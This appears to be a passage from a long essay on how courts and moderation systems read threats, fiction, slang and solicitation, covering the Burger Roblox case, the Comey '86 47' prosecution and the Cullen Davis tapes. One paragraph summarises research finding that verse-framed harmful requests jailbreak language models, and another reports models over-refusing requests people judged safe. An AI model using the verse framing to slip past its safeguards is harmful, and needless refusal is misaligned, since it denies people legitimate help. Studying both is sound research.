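This reasoning is sound for one half of the *Counterman* test, because a man's searches cannot make his words sound more serious to people who don't know about them. But prosecutors also have to prove that the speaker was aware that others might take his words as threats, and his conduct elsewhere is relevant to that. Someone who looks up tickets for a concert and then names its date is less likely to be making up lines for a character. If he was not making them up, he probably realised that others might believe him.

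Some of the evidence had a much weaker connection to the charges. The prosecutors' list included a post in which Burger said that his highest ambition was to be a successful serial killer. A jury might well conclude from this that he was dangerous, but the prosecution did not have to prove that, and the post reveals little about how he expected players in Church to understand him ten months later.

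### The appeal

On 19 March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit unanimously reversed Albright's decision and sent the case back for trial. The three judges held that Albright should have let a jury decide the disputed factual question of whether a reasonable player in Church would have thought Burger was role-playing. Two players were ready to testify that they had not thought he was, so Albright's statement that all the participants understood the game as fiction was itself in dispute. The judges did not hold that Burger had made a threat.

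The judges accepted that genre matters, since people might reasonably take a line in a play or a film differently from the same line in an anonymous voicemail. But they said that speaking on Roblox "does not categorically immunize someone from the criminal code". They did not rule on whether a jury could use Burger's searches to interpret his words.

Courts sometimes settle the question of genre without a trial. The Volokh Conspiracy compares Burger's case with *State v. Metzinger* (2015), in which a St. Louis baseball fan tweeted jokes about pressure cookers while his team was playing Boston in the World Series, six months after two men bombed the Boston Marathon with pressure cookers. A Missouri appeals court found the jokes tasteless but held that they were not true threats. The prosecution had not disputed that they were trash talk between sports fans, whereas the main dispute in Burger's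 case was over what kind of talk Burger's was.

After the appeal, each side has to support its claims about a fictional setting with evidence. The platform's name is not enough, and the relevant evidence is what people usually did in that place and how they understood this speaker.

The evidence on both points was thin. The two witnesses were the people alarmed enough to call the FBI, and players who took Burger for a troll had no reason to contact anyone. The friend who promised to pray for him could have been a real supporter or a player improvising a scene. Court Watch pointed out that the judges' list of skinheads and SS officers in Church closely follows Beck's account of the game, which the defence had already used in its brief. Beck was describing a visit in November 2025, ten months after Burger typed his messages there.

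### The same lyric under two labels

Jurors deciding whether Burger was playing a part will bring their own ideas about what kind of people spend time in such games. Psychologists studying a similar problem with songs found that people judge violent lyrics partly by the genre they believe they are reading.

In *Bad Rap for Rap* (1996), Carrie Fried used the lyrics of an old folk song about a man who shoots a police officer. She told some people that the lyrics were rap and others that they were country music. In a second experiment, she varied the race of the supposed singer. People who thought the lyrics were rap, or that the singer was Black, found them more objectionable, worried more about their consequences and were more willing to support government regulation.

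Stuart Fischoff (1999), in *Gangsta' Rap and a Murder in Bakersfield*, asked how lyrics affect their writer's reputation. He described a hypothetical 18-year-old Black student, a champion athlete with a good academic record. Some participants learned that the student was accused of murder, and some read violent, sexually explicit rap lyrics that he had supposedly written. Those who read the lyrics thought him more capable of murder. The lyrics also damaged opinions of his personality more than the murder charge did.

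Both experiments date from the 1990s, when politicians and police groups were campaigning against rap, so the results might have reflected the mood of the time. Adam Dunbar, Charis Kubrin and Nicholas Scurich (2016) therefore repeated Fried's comparison in *The Threatening Nature of "Rap" Music*. Participants again found the same lyric more offensive and in greater need of regulation when it was labeled "rap" instead of "country", and they also took it more literally. A second experiment with a different lyric produced the same pattern. In a third, the researchers also varied the songwriter's race. The rap label still made judgments harsher, but race had no detectable effect, unlike in Fried's study.

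The finding about literalness matters most for threats. Listeners generally assume that the singer of a country murder ballad is telling a story, but many participants seem to have been less willing to assume this about rap. The studies give a reason to doubt that jurors can reliably recognise a performance. They do not measure how often a label changes a verdict, because participants rated lyrics in an experiment rather than deciding whether to convict someone after hearing all the evidence.

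### Lyrics in court

Rap lyrics sometimes reach criminal courts because the song itself is the alleged threat. In 2012 Jamal Knox, a rapper in Pittsburgh, recorded a song that described killing police officers and named two who had arrested him and were due to testify against him. The song ended up on YouTube. In 2018 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld his convictions for making terroristic threats and intimidating witnesses. His lawyers argued, as Elonis had, that he was performing as a character, but the court gave weight to the use of the officers' real names and to a line about when their shifts ended.

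More often, prosecutors use lyrics as evidence of some other crime. At Vonte Skinner's trial for attempted murder in New Jersey, they read the jury pages of his violent lyrics, many written years before the shooting. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that this was unfair, noting that no one would assume Bob Marley shot a sheriff because he wrote a song about it. The court required prosecutors to show a strong connection between the crime and specific details in such lyrics before using them as evidence.

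California wrote a similar idea into law in 2022. Before admitting a song, story or other creative work as evidence, a judge must assume that it has little value as a literal account of events, unless the defendant created it close to the time of the crime, it closely resembles the crime, or it contains details that were not public. The judge must also consider the risk that jurors will treat the work as proof of a violent character, and the risk of racial bias. Louisiana passed its own law in 2023.

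These rules work best when the lyrics are evidence of something else. If a song is the alleged threat, as Knox's was, a judge can hardly keep it from the jury. But the question about matching details is still useful, because it directs attention to where a fiction refers to real people or events, such as Knox's officers or Burger's date, rather than to its genre. The date of a real upcoming concert in a nearby city is harder to explain as part of a character than "a grievous wound", which any villain might say.

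The match with a real concert is not conclusive. Novelists often use real streets and dates, and Burger could have picked the concert to make his character more convincing. Investigators also had to discover the match, since the message itself doesn't show that a concert was planned for that day.

### How graders handle fiction, quotation and dialect

Beck reports that Roblox uses AI to moderate its chat and replaces forbidden text with hash marks. The company's rules ban content that "depicts, supports, glorifies, or promotes" terrorist organisations. The word "depicts" makes genre irrelevant, because a player who only acts the part of a terrorist breaks the rule too. A rule that leaves no room for fiction is simpler to apply, but it also forbids a good deal of harmless play. Yet during several hours in the game Church, Beck saw players discuss violent jihad and deny the Holocaust without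 the software stopping them.

Beck also saw a player joke repeatedly that "things are in motion", a phrase from the criminal complaint against Burger. Burger used the words to say something about his plans, real or invented, while the later player repeated them to make fun of the case. Philosophers call this the difference between *use* and *mention*. A filter that had learned to flag the phrase would have treated both players alike.

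Language models have made the same mistake. Kristina Gligorić, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2024) showed in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that models often flagged people who quoted hateful or false statements to argue against them. The models made fewer of these errors when the prompt explained the difference between making a statement and quoting it. A similar explanation in a policy text might therefore help, but a grader can apply it only if its input includes enough of the conversation to show that someone is quoting.

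Dialect causes a similar problem, since the grader may react to how a person writes instead of what they mean. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Maarten Sap and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The classifiers had learned this partly from human raters. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably written in, so context that was not obvious to them from the text improved their judgment.

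Later models have the same problem. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models hypothetical criminal cases in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written or said. The models convicted speakers of African American English in about 69% of cases and speakers of standard American English in about 62%. The setup resembles Fischoff's experiment, with a language model in place of the juror. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Joel Mire and colleagues examined reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. These matched human preferences about 4% less often, on average, when the texts were in African American English.

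Fiction and role-play are harder to test, because the right label depends on facts about the situation. *CASE-Bench* (Guangzhi Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. The researchers showed more than 2,000 people requests that might be harmful, described who was asking and in what setting, and asked whether a chatbot should answer. The setting changed people's judgments substantially. The models the researchers tested often disagreed with the human raters, and commercial models in particular tended to refuse requests that people considered safe in context. Burger's lawyers accused the prosecutors of the same error, reading the words and ignoring the setting.

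### When a story covers a plan

The opposite error is to let the setting excuse everything. A person can announce a real intention through a character, which is what prosecutors say Burger did. A person can also ask a chatbot for a story in order to get dangerous information that the story would contain. Piercosma Bisconti and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism* that putting harmful requests into verse was often enough to get past the safeguards of the 25 models they tested. Hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. The models had apparently learned to recognise dangerous requests partly by their usual style.

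A fictional frame matters a great deal when a grader is judging whether a user is threatening someone, because a character's threat is usually not the author's. It matters very little when the grader is checking whether a chatbot's reply contains working instructions for causing serious harm, because the instructions work just as well when a character recites them. A policy that simply exempts fiction would therefore be too lenient about harmful instructions, while one that ignores fiction would flag many novelists for making threats.

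## The “86 47” prosecution of James Comey: words with disputed meaning

On 15 May 2025 James Comey, a former director of the FBI, posted a photograph on Instagram of seashells on a North Carolina beach that formed the numbers "86 47". Federal prosecutors say this was a call to kill Donald Trump, the 47th president. Comey says he took it as a call to get Trump out of office. The lawyers disagree about what the words mean, whereas in James Burger's case the words were alarming on their face and the lawyers argued about whether he was playing a part.

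A grand jury indicted Comey on 28 April 2026 for threatening the president and for transmitting the threat across state lines. Judge Louise Flanagan was due to arraign him on 30 September and try him from 21 October. She had not ruled on his motions to dismiss when she moved both dates into 2027 on 25 September, according to Raw Story's *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027* (2026). Weston (2026) reports in *Federal case against former FBI Director James Comey in New Bern delayed* that the defence asked for the delay, and that the arraignment is now set for January and the trial for February. The case was still pending in late October, when Roberts (2026) wrote in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case* that it might well go to trial.

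### From the beach to the indictment

In *The FBI proved Comey's innocence. The DOJ indicted anyway* (2026), Roger Parloff reconstructs the investigation from court filings. He openly sides with Comey but quotes the documents at length. Comey told investigators that he first took the numbers for an address. His wife Patrice, a former waitress, explained that restaurant staff say "86" when a dish has run out or when they want to get rid of something. She texted him a search result giving that meaning, and two minutes later he posted the photograph with the caption "Cool shell formation on my beach walk".

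Some conservatives immediately called the post an incitement to murder. Comey deleted it that afternoon and wrote that he had assumed the shells were a political message and "didn't realize some folks associate those numbers with violence". Trump told Fox News the next morning that even a child would know the numbers meant assassination.

Investigators then spent eleven months looking for evidence that "86" was mafia slang for killing and that Comey knew it. He could have learned such slang as the lead prosecutor at a 1993 trial of members of the Gambino crime family. They needed evidence of his state of mind because both charges require him to have made the threat "knowingly and willfully", a stricter standard than the minimum of recklessness set in *Counterman*. According to Law & Crime, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in May 2026 that the case rested on a "body of evidence"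 and not just on one Instagram post.

### Who should decide what it meant

Comey asked Flanagan to dismiss the indictment on two grounds: that Trump's administration is prosecuting him out of revenge, and that the photograph was not a threat. In *Trump's posts may prove Comey's vindictive and selective prosecution claims*, Calvert (2026) thinks the president's social media posts may support the revenge claim.

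In the second argument of *James B. Comey Jr.'s Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (Comey, 2026), his lawyers say that "86" ordinarily means "throw out" or "get rid of", and that people had long used it this way about politicians. A former Republican official founded a committee called Eighty-Six Trump in 2019, and the former congressman Matt Gaetz boasted in 2024 that his side had "86'd" three Republican leaders. Even if some readers did think of violence, the lawyers argue, the post was political hyperbole like the remark in *Watts*. They add that even a real call for violence would have been addressed to other people, and that Comey had not said he would do anything himself.

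The last argument is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the meaning of "86". In *United States v. White* (2012), a man had written online that an activist "must be killed". The appeals court that covers North Carolina held that this was not a true threat because he had called on others to act but had not expressed an intention to act himself. Neda Joudeh's wish about "someone" also didn't express an intention to act personally.

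In its response, the United States (2026) argued that a jury must decide what the post meant after hearing the full context. Prosecutors relied on the appeals court's ruling in Burger's case, which had sent a similar dispute to trial. As context, they listed recent attempts to assassinate Trump, the alarm of people who saw the post, and Comey's possible wish for publicity, since his novel *FDR Drive* was due out five days later. In the novel, a federal prosecutor pursues a podcaster whose followers attack the people he names. Prosecutors drew on this plot to describe Comey as "a charismatic leader" who had sent his followers a coded message.

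The prosecutors had a legal reason for this comparison. In *United States v. Wheeler* (2015), another appeals court held that urging followers to kill particular people can be a true threat if a reasonable person might think the followers would obey. *James B. Comey Jr.'s Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) answers that nobody would think this of the strangers who saw his Instagram page. It accuses the government of trying to prosecute incitement under a law against threats, and points out that people looking at the photograph could not have read a novel that was not yet on sale. Prosecutors say that Comey's Instagram page included a magazine's summary of the plot. If he posted it before the photograph, some followers may have known the premise, but that would not give him control over them.

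In their reply, Comey's lawyers also distinguish *linguistic context*, which is how people generally use a phrase, from *factual context*, which is the circumstances of a particular statement. They say a judge can establish the linguistic context from dictionaries and public records, as judges do when interpreting a statute. The two kinds of context overlap, because how people used "86 47" in 2025 is itself a fact. But the examples are public, and Comey's lawyers say the government does not contest them. In Burger's case, by contrast, the two sides disputed how players understood one another.

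### The evidence about "86"

Dictionaries show that "86" can mean "to kill." The 2005 edition of *Cassell's Dictionary of Slang* dates this sense to the 1970s. Merriam-Webster mentions it in an online article but leaves it out of its dictionary because it is recent and rare. Prosecutors also cited a Wikipedia entry, but that entry drew on Cassell's, so it was hardly independent evidence. Slang dictionaries deliberately include unusual senses, so an entry shows that some people have used a word that way, but not how many, or which sense would occur to someone scrolling through Instagram.

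The investigators found only a few scattered examples of the violent sense, including one in a James Ellroy crime novel. In a 1991 *New York Times* article, a soldier in the Gulf War complained about men "getting eighty-sixed". The reporter explained that this was military jargon for being killed in action, presumably because most readers would not have known that meaning.

Searches for mafia usage were less successful. Parloff recounts that the FBI's New York office found nothing relevant in its file on the Gambino case. By the day before the indictment, investigators had searched 36 transcripts from the 1993 trial without finding "eighty-six" or any variant of it. They also found nothing in a transcript from the 1980s trial of New York's mafia bosses, where Rudolph Giuliani had claimed the term came up. These results are good evidence that Comey did not learn the violent meaning at the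 1993 trial, but weaker evidence about how gangsters talk in private.

After the indictment, the FBI interviewed two agents who had worked on the Gambino case. One, who had retired, had used "86" all his life and never understood it to mean kill. The other had nothing useful to offer. The prosecution's best witness was Salvatore "Sammy the Bull" Gravano, a former Gambino underboss who has admitted involvement in 19 murders. He said that "86" meant kill to a gangster and that Comey must have known this, but he did not recall ever discussing the term with Comey. He added that the term would be hard to find in FBI files because mobsters avoided such words in front of officers.

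Gravano also recommended that the government consult John Gleeson, a former mafia prosecutor and judge, but Gleeson volunteered for the defence. In his declaration he called the theory "preposterous". He had listened to many hours of secret recordings from mafia social clubs, where gangsters spoke more freely than on the telephone, and had spent more than 500 hours questioning informants. Their usual word for killing was "whack", sometimes "clip", and he had never come across "86". His experience largely answers Gravano's point about missing records, although one man's experience cannot rule out every private use. Flanagan probably can't consider the declaration before trial, because it introduces facts that prosecutors could dispute.

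The mafia evidence has a more basic problem. A message can be a threat only if its readers can recognize it as one. Even if Gravano is right, a code known to gangsters would help to prove what Comey knew, but not what an ordinary reader would have understood.

The merchandise is better evidence about ordinary readers. According to Amazon's records, sellers had offered more than 200,000 products bearing "8645", "8646" or "8647" between January 2017 and the day of Comey's post. The numbers refer to Trump's first term, Joe Biden's term and Trump's second, so the slogan was popular with both sides. Amazon had received no complaints or inquiries from law enforcement about these products. But the figure counts listings rather than sales, and the records don't show what buyers thought the slogan meant or whether some liked its ambiguity.

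The records support another of the defence's arguments, that a phrase can mean more than its separate words combined. A "golden boy", for example, isn't made of gold. Prosecutors looked up "86" and "47" separately and combined the definitions, but most people who recognised "86 47" would have known it as a slogan.

### A reader who changed her or his account

Prosecutors also have a text message sent to Patrice Comey that day by a relative of the Comeys, whom the defence calls Person-1. The relative wrote that "86 47" was "a call for violence no matter how you spin it" and hoped that her husband would go to jail. Two residents of Emerald Isle, where the shells were, also alerted the local police chief.

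Person-1's explanations have shifted. According to an agent's summary of a telephone call two days after the post, Person-1 "immediately" perceived a call to remove Trump violently or assassinate him. But in a recorded interview on 21 May, Person-1 described first thinking of a college restaurant job, where "86" meant something was off the menu. Person-1 had then reasoned that a Republican Congress would never impeach Trump, so getting rid of him had to mean violence. Person-1 also mentioned hearing Giuliani claim on a podcast that the term had come up in Comey's mafia cases. Parloff dates that episode to 20 May. If so, it cannot have prompted the text five days earlier, but it may have influenced the interview the next day. By April 2026 Person-1 no longer clearly remembered where the idea had come from.

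Person-1's hostility makes Person-1 a poor stand-in for a reasonable reader, who should not start from the belief that the speaker is a criminal, though it does not prove that the reaction was insincere. The interviews also show how an opinion about Comey could lead someone to find a meaning that the words alone did not convey. Giuliani is an even odder witness for the violent reading, because he admitted in another broadcast that he would have taken the shells for a licence plate or a PIN if his "boys" had not explained them to him.

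### A flag beside the word "impeach"

Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia has already ruled in a case involving the same numbers. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) concerns an "8647" flag at a round-the-clock protest calling for Trump's impeachment. On 12 May 2026, Secret Service officers followed up a telephone call about the flag by asking a volunteer what it meant. She said she had only ever heard that it meant Trump shouldn't be in office, and that she wanted him to "live forever and rot in jail". The officers seemed satisfied, but about 25 minutes later two others came and read her her rights. Two weeks after that, police arrived at 5 a.m. and asked another volunteer to take the flag down, citing a section of the criminal code that does not exist.

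Moss ruled on 29 June that the flag was neither a true threat nor incitement. He accepted that "86" has no single meaning and looked at the context. The flag had stars on it rather than knives or nooses, and it hung beside four signs reading "IMPEACH. CONVICT. REMOVE." At an earlier hearing the government's lawyer had suggested that even "remove" might mean kill, a way of reading that could turn ordinary political slogans into threats.

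The government also argued that the public had learned the violent meaning from news coverage of Comey's indictment. Moss replied that the articles mostly explained the ordinary meaning, and that the protesters had bought their flag in October 2025, six months before the indictment. The date matters because publicity can change what a slogan means, and a speaker can be held only to the meanings it had when he spoke.

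The ruling helps Comey but does not bind Flanagan. Moss ruled in a civil lawsuit, on a complete record of undisputed facts. The shells had no impeachment banners beside them, although Comey's earlier posts, including one supporting Kamala Harris for president, gave his followers some idea of his politics.

Coded language can be a true threat when past events have made its meaning clear. In *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002), anti-abortion activists published posters that named doctors and resembled "wanted" notices but contained no explicit threat. Three doctors had been murdered after appearing on similar posters. A federal appeals court held, by six votes to five, that the activists' posters were true threats. The doctors they named had good reason to know what being on such a poster meant. Prosecutors have described many attempts on Trump's life, but Comey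 notes in his reply that they do not claim any of those attempts involved "86 47".

### The Secret Service's one-day keyword rule

At 10:33 on the morning after Comey's post, the Secret Service instructed agents to treat "8647" as possible coded language for killing the president. It withdrew the instruction at 11:12 that night. Parloff quotes a senior official who wrote that agents could not be expected to "document all of these references to 8647". They were to go back to normal unless someone was also "inciting violence along with those numbers or adding egregious and threatening language".

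This was a crude natural experiment in keyword flagging. The rule lasted less than 13 hours and produced so many matches that it overwhelmed the agents before anyone could work out how many were threats. The slogan was already printed on thousands of T-shirts, and with so many harmless uses, most matches were bound to be false positives. The official's replacement rule required something more than the numbers, which would improve precision but miss an attacker who posted only the numbers.

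The timing exaggerates the problem, because people across the country were discussing the phrase that day. But the agency continued to look into it, and by mid-2026 told Moss that it had investigated, or was investigating, more than 1,300 uses of "86-47" as a threat, mostly online. That figure doesn't measure how often the phrase accompanied a real plan.

Moss called the agency's vigilance understandable but held that a mere possibility of violence could not justify censoring the flag. A keyword might therefore be a good reason for an officer to ask a question, but not to take anything down. A company that uses keywords to select messages for review needs enough reviewers to handle the volume, and it should not treat a match alone as a finding.

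### How linguists would investigate it

A forensic linguist, who applies the study of language to legal disputes, would want to know how people used "86 47" before the post. Dictionaries list the possible senses. To find out which are common, linguists search a *corpus*, a large collection of real texts. They retrieve every example of a phrase, or a random sample, read the surrounding words, and count how often each sense occurs. Ideally, two people classify the examples independently, so that one person's assumptions do not decide the result.

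For Comey's post, the corpus would have to consist largely of social media from before 15 May 2025, because later examples would include thousands of people arguing about Comey. The choice of sources also matters, since crime novels would overrepresent the violent sense of "86" and restaurant reviews would underrepresent it. Even a well-chosen corpus shows only how often each meaning is used, and a speaker may intend a rare one.

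Researchers could test understanding more directly with a survey. They could show people the photograph and caption, ask what they think the post means before mentioning violence, and show a comparison group a similar post with different numbers. American courts are familiar with such surveys from trademark cases. In 1975, a federal court relied on one in which 68% of respondents identified "Teflon" as a brand name. But a survey about the seashells would now be hard to do well, since many respondents will have heard of the prosecution.

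These methods do not always give the same answer. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), the law professor Kevin Tobia asked some people whether various objects counted as, for example, a "vehicle". He gave others only a dictionary definition or examples from a corpus. The groups often reached different verdicts, so a judge who consults a dictionary may not learn what ordinary people think.

Before an expert can testify in a federal trial, the judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury and rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. Judges often let police officers explain drug dealers' slang, but they are more reluctant to let linguists tell jurors what ordinary English means. This is awkward for the prosecution, because jurors do not need Gravano to explain the violent sense of "86" if it is common knowledge, and if they do need him, ordinary Instagram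 users probably would not have understood it either.

### Language models as reasonable readers

According to Parloff, investigators also put questions to Google's AI and ChatGPT around the time of the May 2026 interviews. When they asked whether "86" had ever meant killing, one tool's answer was yes, but that this was "far from its most common usage". The answer mentioned two slang dictionaries and Merriam-Webster's reasons for leaving the sense out. Trump had repeated the story that the term came from mobsters burying bodies eight miles out of town and six feet under. The answer identified this story as an urban legend.

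This was a decent summary of the reference books, but it added no new evidence. The question was also too easy to answer yes, since a single example would be enough. A better question would have been how someone seeing the photograph on 15 May 2025 would have understood it.

Some judges and scholars think language models could help with such questions. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In a later case he asked three models about the phrase "physically restrained" ten times each to see how much their answers varied. He suggested using the answers alongside dictionaries.

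In *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), Yonathan Arbel tested whether models could predict how ordinary people judge reasonableness. He compared human participants with models in randomised experiments, collecting more than 10,000 simulated judgments. He changed details of a scenario and checked whether people and models shifted in the same direction, which is a harder test than checking whether they give the same answer once. Some models reproduced the human patterns. In negligence cases, for instance, these models and the human participants gave more weight to social cues, such as what other people usually do, than to whether a precaution was worth its cost, although legal textbooks stress the cost. Arbel proposes that judges use such simulations to check their own intuitions, which may differ from the public's.

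Brandon Waldon, Kevin Tobia and colleagues are much more sceptical in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2025). They argue that a chatbot is a commercial product, not a neutral record of how people use words. Its developers choose the training data and then adjust its behaviour, and outsiders often can't tell how those choices affected an answer. A lawyer can also reword a question until the chatbot gives a convenient reply. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama, Waldon and colleagues found that changing a question's format could reverse a model's interpretation, and that the models' answers matched human judgments only weakly to moderately.

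These objections are convincing when someone asks a chatbot what a word means and quotes the reply in court. They are weaker against Arbel's method, because he compared the models' answers with those of real people. But the models' success in predicting people's judgments about carelessness does not show that they can predict how the public interprets political slang, so someone would have to repeat the comparison with disputed threats.

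"86 47" would be a particularly difficult test. A model trained on text from after May 2025 has probably learned Trump's interpretation, Comey's denial and months of commentary on both, and telling it to ignore them may not work. An older model would avoid that problem, though it might know less about the slogan. If one in twenty simulated readers saw a call to murder, Flanagan would still have to decide whether those readers were reasonable, since the true-threat test does not set a percentage.

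## The Cullen Davis tapes and United States v. Hansen: solicitation

In 1979 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, had to decide whether T. Cullen Davis, a wealthy businessman, had asked an employee to arrange the murder of a judge. In a transcript printed in newspapers, the employee told Davis that the judge was dead, and Davis replied, "Good". The word itself was easy to understand, unlike the slang term "86", but Davis may have been talking about something else.

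### What the offence requires

Many American states base their solicitation law on section 5.02 of the Model Penal Code, adopted in 1962 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Before then, according to the treatise chapter *§ 28.01 General Principles*, most state codes punished only the solicitation of particular crimes, such as murder. Under the Code, a person commits solicitation if he commands, encourages or requests another person to engage in specific criminal conduct, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. Pennsylvania's version, in Counsel Stack's *18 Pa. Cons. Stat. § 902*, is almost identical but uses "intent" instead of "purpose".

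Requiring purpose is much stricter than requiring recklessness, the standard *Counterman* sets for threats. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #18* (2018), which proposed a similar law for Washington, gives the example of a salesman who persuades a customer to buy a car, knowing the customer will use it to rob a bank. The salesman is not guilty of soliciting robbery unless he also wants the robbery to happen.

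The speaker must also have a specific crime in mind, though he need not explain how to commit it. Telling people to "go out and revolt" is too general. But under the commission's draft, a letter that only lists reasons for killing a particular man can be enough if the writer hopes it will persuade the reader to kill him.

Solicitation is complete as soon as the speaker makes the request. As under the federal statute, the person he asks need not be willing or able to commit the crime, so asking a man in a coma or an undercover police officer is enough. The request usually need not arrive either. Under the draft, a person who posts a written request for murder is guilty of solicitation even if the carrier loses it, whereas Austin would have treated a threatening letter lost in the post as only an attempt to threaten. If the police stop the sender on the way to the post office, he is not yet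 guilty, because he still has something left to do.

A speaker who changes his mind has a defence called *renunciation* only if he talks the other person out of the crime or prevents it in some other way, and his change of heart is complete and voluntary. The Code's definitions, which the casebook site H2O reproduces, exclude a speaker who stops because he has become more likely to get caught, or who postpones the crime or switches to a similar victim. The Hawaii State Legislature explains in its commentary that renunciation suggests the speaker lacked the firm purpose that makes people who solicit crimes dangerous.

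### What Davis was answering

Roger Shuy, a linguist who testified for Cullen Davis, describes the case in Language Log's *Texas v. Davis*. Davis had already stood trial after a masked intruder killed two people at the mansion where his estranged wife, Priscilla, lived, and a jury had acquitted him. Nine months after the acquittal, during the divorce, his employee David McCrory told the police that Davis had asked him to find a hit man. Shuy names four intended victims: Priscilla, the divorce judge Joe Eidson and two witnesses from the earlier trial. Crime Library, a true-crime website, puts the number at more than a dozen. Davis said he had only hired McCrory to follow Priscilla and the judge, whom he suspected of having an affair.

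The FBI fitted McCrory with a hidden microphone, and he recorded four conversations. Prosecutors also had a staged photograph of the judge curled up in the boot of a car, with ketchup on his back to look like blood. They said McCrory had shown it to Davis as proof of the killing, but Davis denied this. The first trial, in Houston, ended with a hung jury. The second was in its second month when the defence lawyer, Richard "Racehorse" Haynes, sent Shuy the tapes.

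Shuy used *topic analysis*, a standard technique of noting who introduces each subject and how the other person responds. He found that it was always McCrory who brought up the killings, usually in vague terms such as "doing" the judge. Davis responded by saying nothing, coughing, clearing his throat or changing the subject.

The newspaper transcript was the obvious exception. After Davis said "Good", McCrory offered to "get the rest of them" and asked whether Davis wanted "a bunch of people dead, right?" Davis answered, "Alright, but—" and said he needed an alibi ready for Art, McCrory's boss. Shuy thought this was an odd concern if a hit man had already killed the judge.

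Shuy compared the sound recording with a video that FBI agents had shot from a van across the car park. The video showed Davis getting out of the car and walking round to the boot, saying he was going to fetch his sunglasses. The two men had been discussing Art, and Davis kept talking about him, shouting so that McCrory could hear. McCrory, sitting beside the microphone, talked about murder in a nearly normal voice. Shuy made the jury a chart with each man's words in a separate column and brackets where they spoke at once, and invited the jurors to read one column at a time.

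| Davis's words | In the newspaper transcript | On Shuy's chart |
|---|---|---|
| **"Good"** | A reply to the news that the judge is dead | The end of a request for "advanced notice", which Davis began while discussing Art |
| **"Alright"** | A reply to the question about wanting people dead | The start of his next remark about Art |
| **The request for warning** | Apparently about the murders | About knowing in advance when McCrory will miss work |

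After testifying, Shuy learned that Davis's story about the spying explained the alibi. If McCrory was missing work to follow Priscilla, Davis needed a way to explain the absences to Art.

This account is persuasive about the timing, but Shuy does not explain a discrepancy in the wording. The newspapers quoted McCrory as saying "I got Judge Eidson dead for you", while the chart has only "Now I got j-" at that point. Either the newspaper transcript was wrong about what McCrory said as well as when he said it, or the chart omitted the most damaging line.

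Shuy's later book, *Creating Language Crimes*, is about how secret recordings can make innocent people sound guilty. Linfoot-Ham's (2005) review of the same title reports that he identified eleven strategies that informants and undercover officers use. Shuy called McCrory's strategy a "hit and run", in which the person wearing the microphone makes a damaging remark and moves on before the other person can deal with it. People often let odd remarks pass, out of politeness or because they expect to understand them later, but anyone who plays the tape may assume that the target's next words are a reply to the remark.

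The jury acquitted Davis of all charges. A photograph in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram (1979) collection, dated 10 November, shows an investigator helping a devastated Judge Eidson out of the courtroom. Shuy believes the jurors liked his analysis, but this is a guess, and they had also heard weeks of other evidence.

### Should a jury hear this kind of evidence?

American courts have generally been wary of expert testimony that analyzes the language of recorded conversations. Tiersma and Solan (2002), in *The Linguist on the Witness Stand*, found that almost every appeals court to publish an opinion on such testimony had allowed trial judges to exclude it. The judges doubted that the method was reliable. They also thought that jurors who speak English can interpret an ordinary conversation without help, and that an expert might confuse them or take over their job of deciding what the defendant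 intended. One New Jersey court described the method as a way of determining a speaker's intent from a secret recording.

Tiersma and Solan think linguists should claim less, pointing out who raised each topic and leaving the jurors to decide what the speakers meant. Many trial judges have let linguists testify in this way, but their rulings seldom appear in published opinions. Limiting the testimony like this seems a reasonable compromise, because jurors did not need an expert to define "good" but did need someone to show them that Davis was standing at the back of the car when he said it.

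Topic analysis has a more serious weakness in solicitation cases. If Davis had ordered the murders before the FBI began recording, as McCrory claimed, then McCrory, not Davis, would naturally have brought them up when he reported back. Davis's coughs and silences could equally have come from guilty caution or innocent confusion. Shuy's analysis was good evidence that the tapes did not contain a request, but not that Davis had never made one. It still helped the defence considerably, because the prosecution had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt.

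In *Entrapment and the Linguistic Analysis of Tapes*, Shuy (1984) argued that the method could help prosecutors as well as defendants. It would presumably help prosecutors if a defendant kept bringing up a murder after the informant had stopped talking about it.

### Requests and abstract advocacy

Davis's lawyers argued about what he had said and heard. In other cases, the words are clear but the speaker may have been asking for a crime or only expressing approval of one. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld a law against offering or requesting child sexual abuse images, with Justice Antonin Scalia writing for seven justices. Michael Williams had offered such images in an internet chat room where he was talking to an undercover agent.

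Scalia held that the First Amendment does not protect offers or requests for illegal material, whether or not money is involved. A person who asks an undercover agent for child pornography breaks the law even if the agent has none. The First Amendment does protect "abstract advocacy", such as the opinion that child pornography should be legal. Scalia included even the sentence "I encourage you to obtain child pornography" in this category. Encouragement becomes an unprotected proposal when the speaker recommends a particular item in order to start a transfer.

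The word "encourage" does not settle whether a sentence is criminal solicitation or protected speech. In *Supreme Court Recognizes Solicitation / Offer to Commit Crime Exception*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh observed that courts would now have to define the boundary between the two. His brief in *Hansen*, which the blog also published, had asked the justices to define it.

### How "encourages" came to mean "solicits"

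Helaman Hansen falsely told people from abroad that they could become American citizens if an American adopted them as adults. More than 450 people joined his programme, and he made nearly $2 million. A jury convicted him under a federal law that applies to anyone who "encourages or induces" a noncitizen to enter or live in the country, knowing or recklessly disregarding that the entry or residence is illegal.

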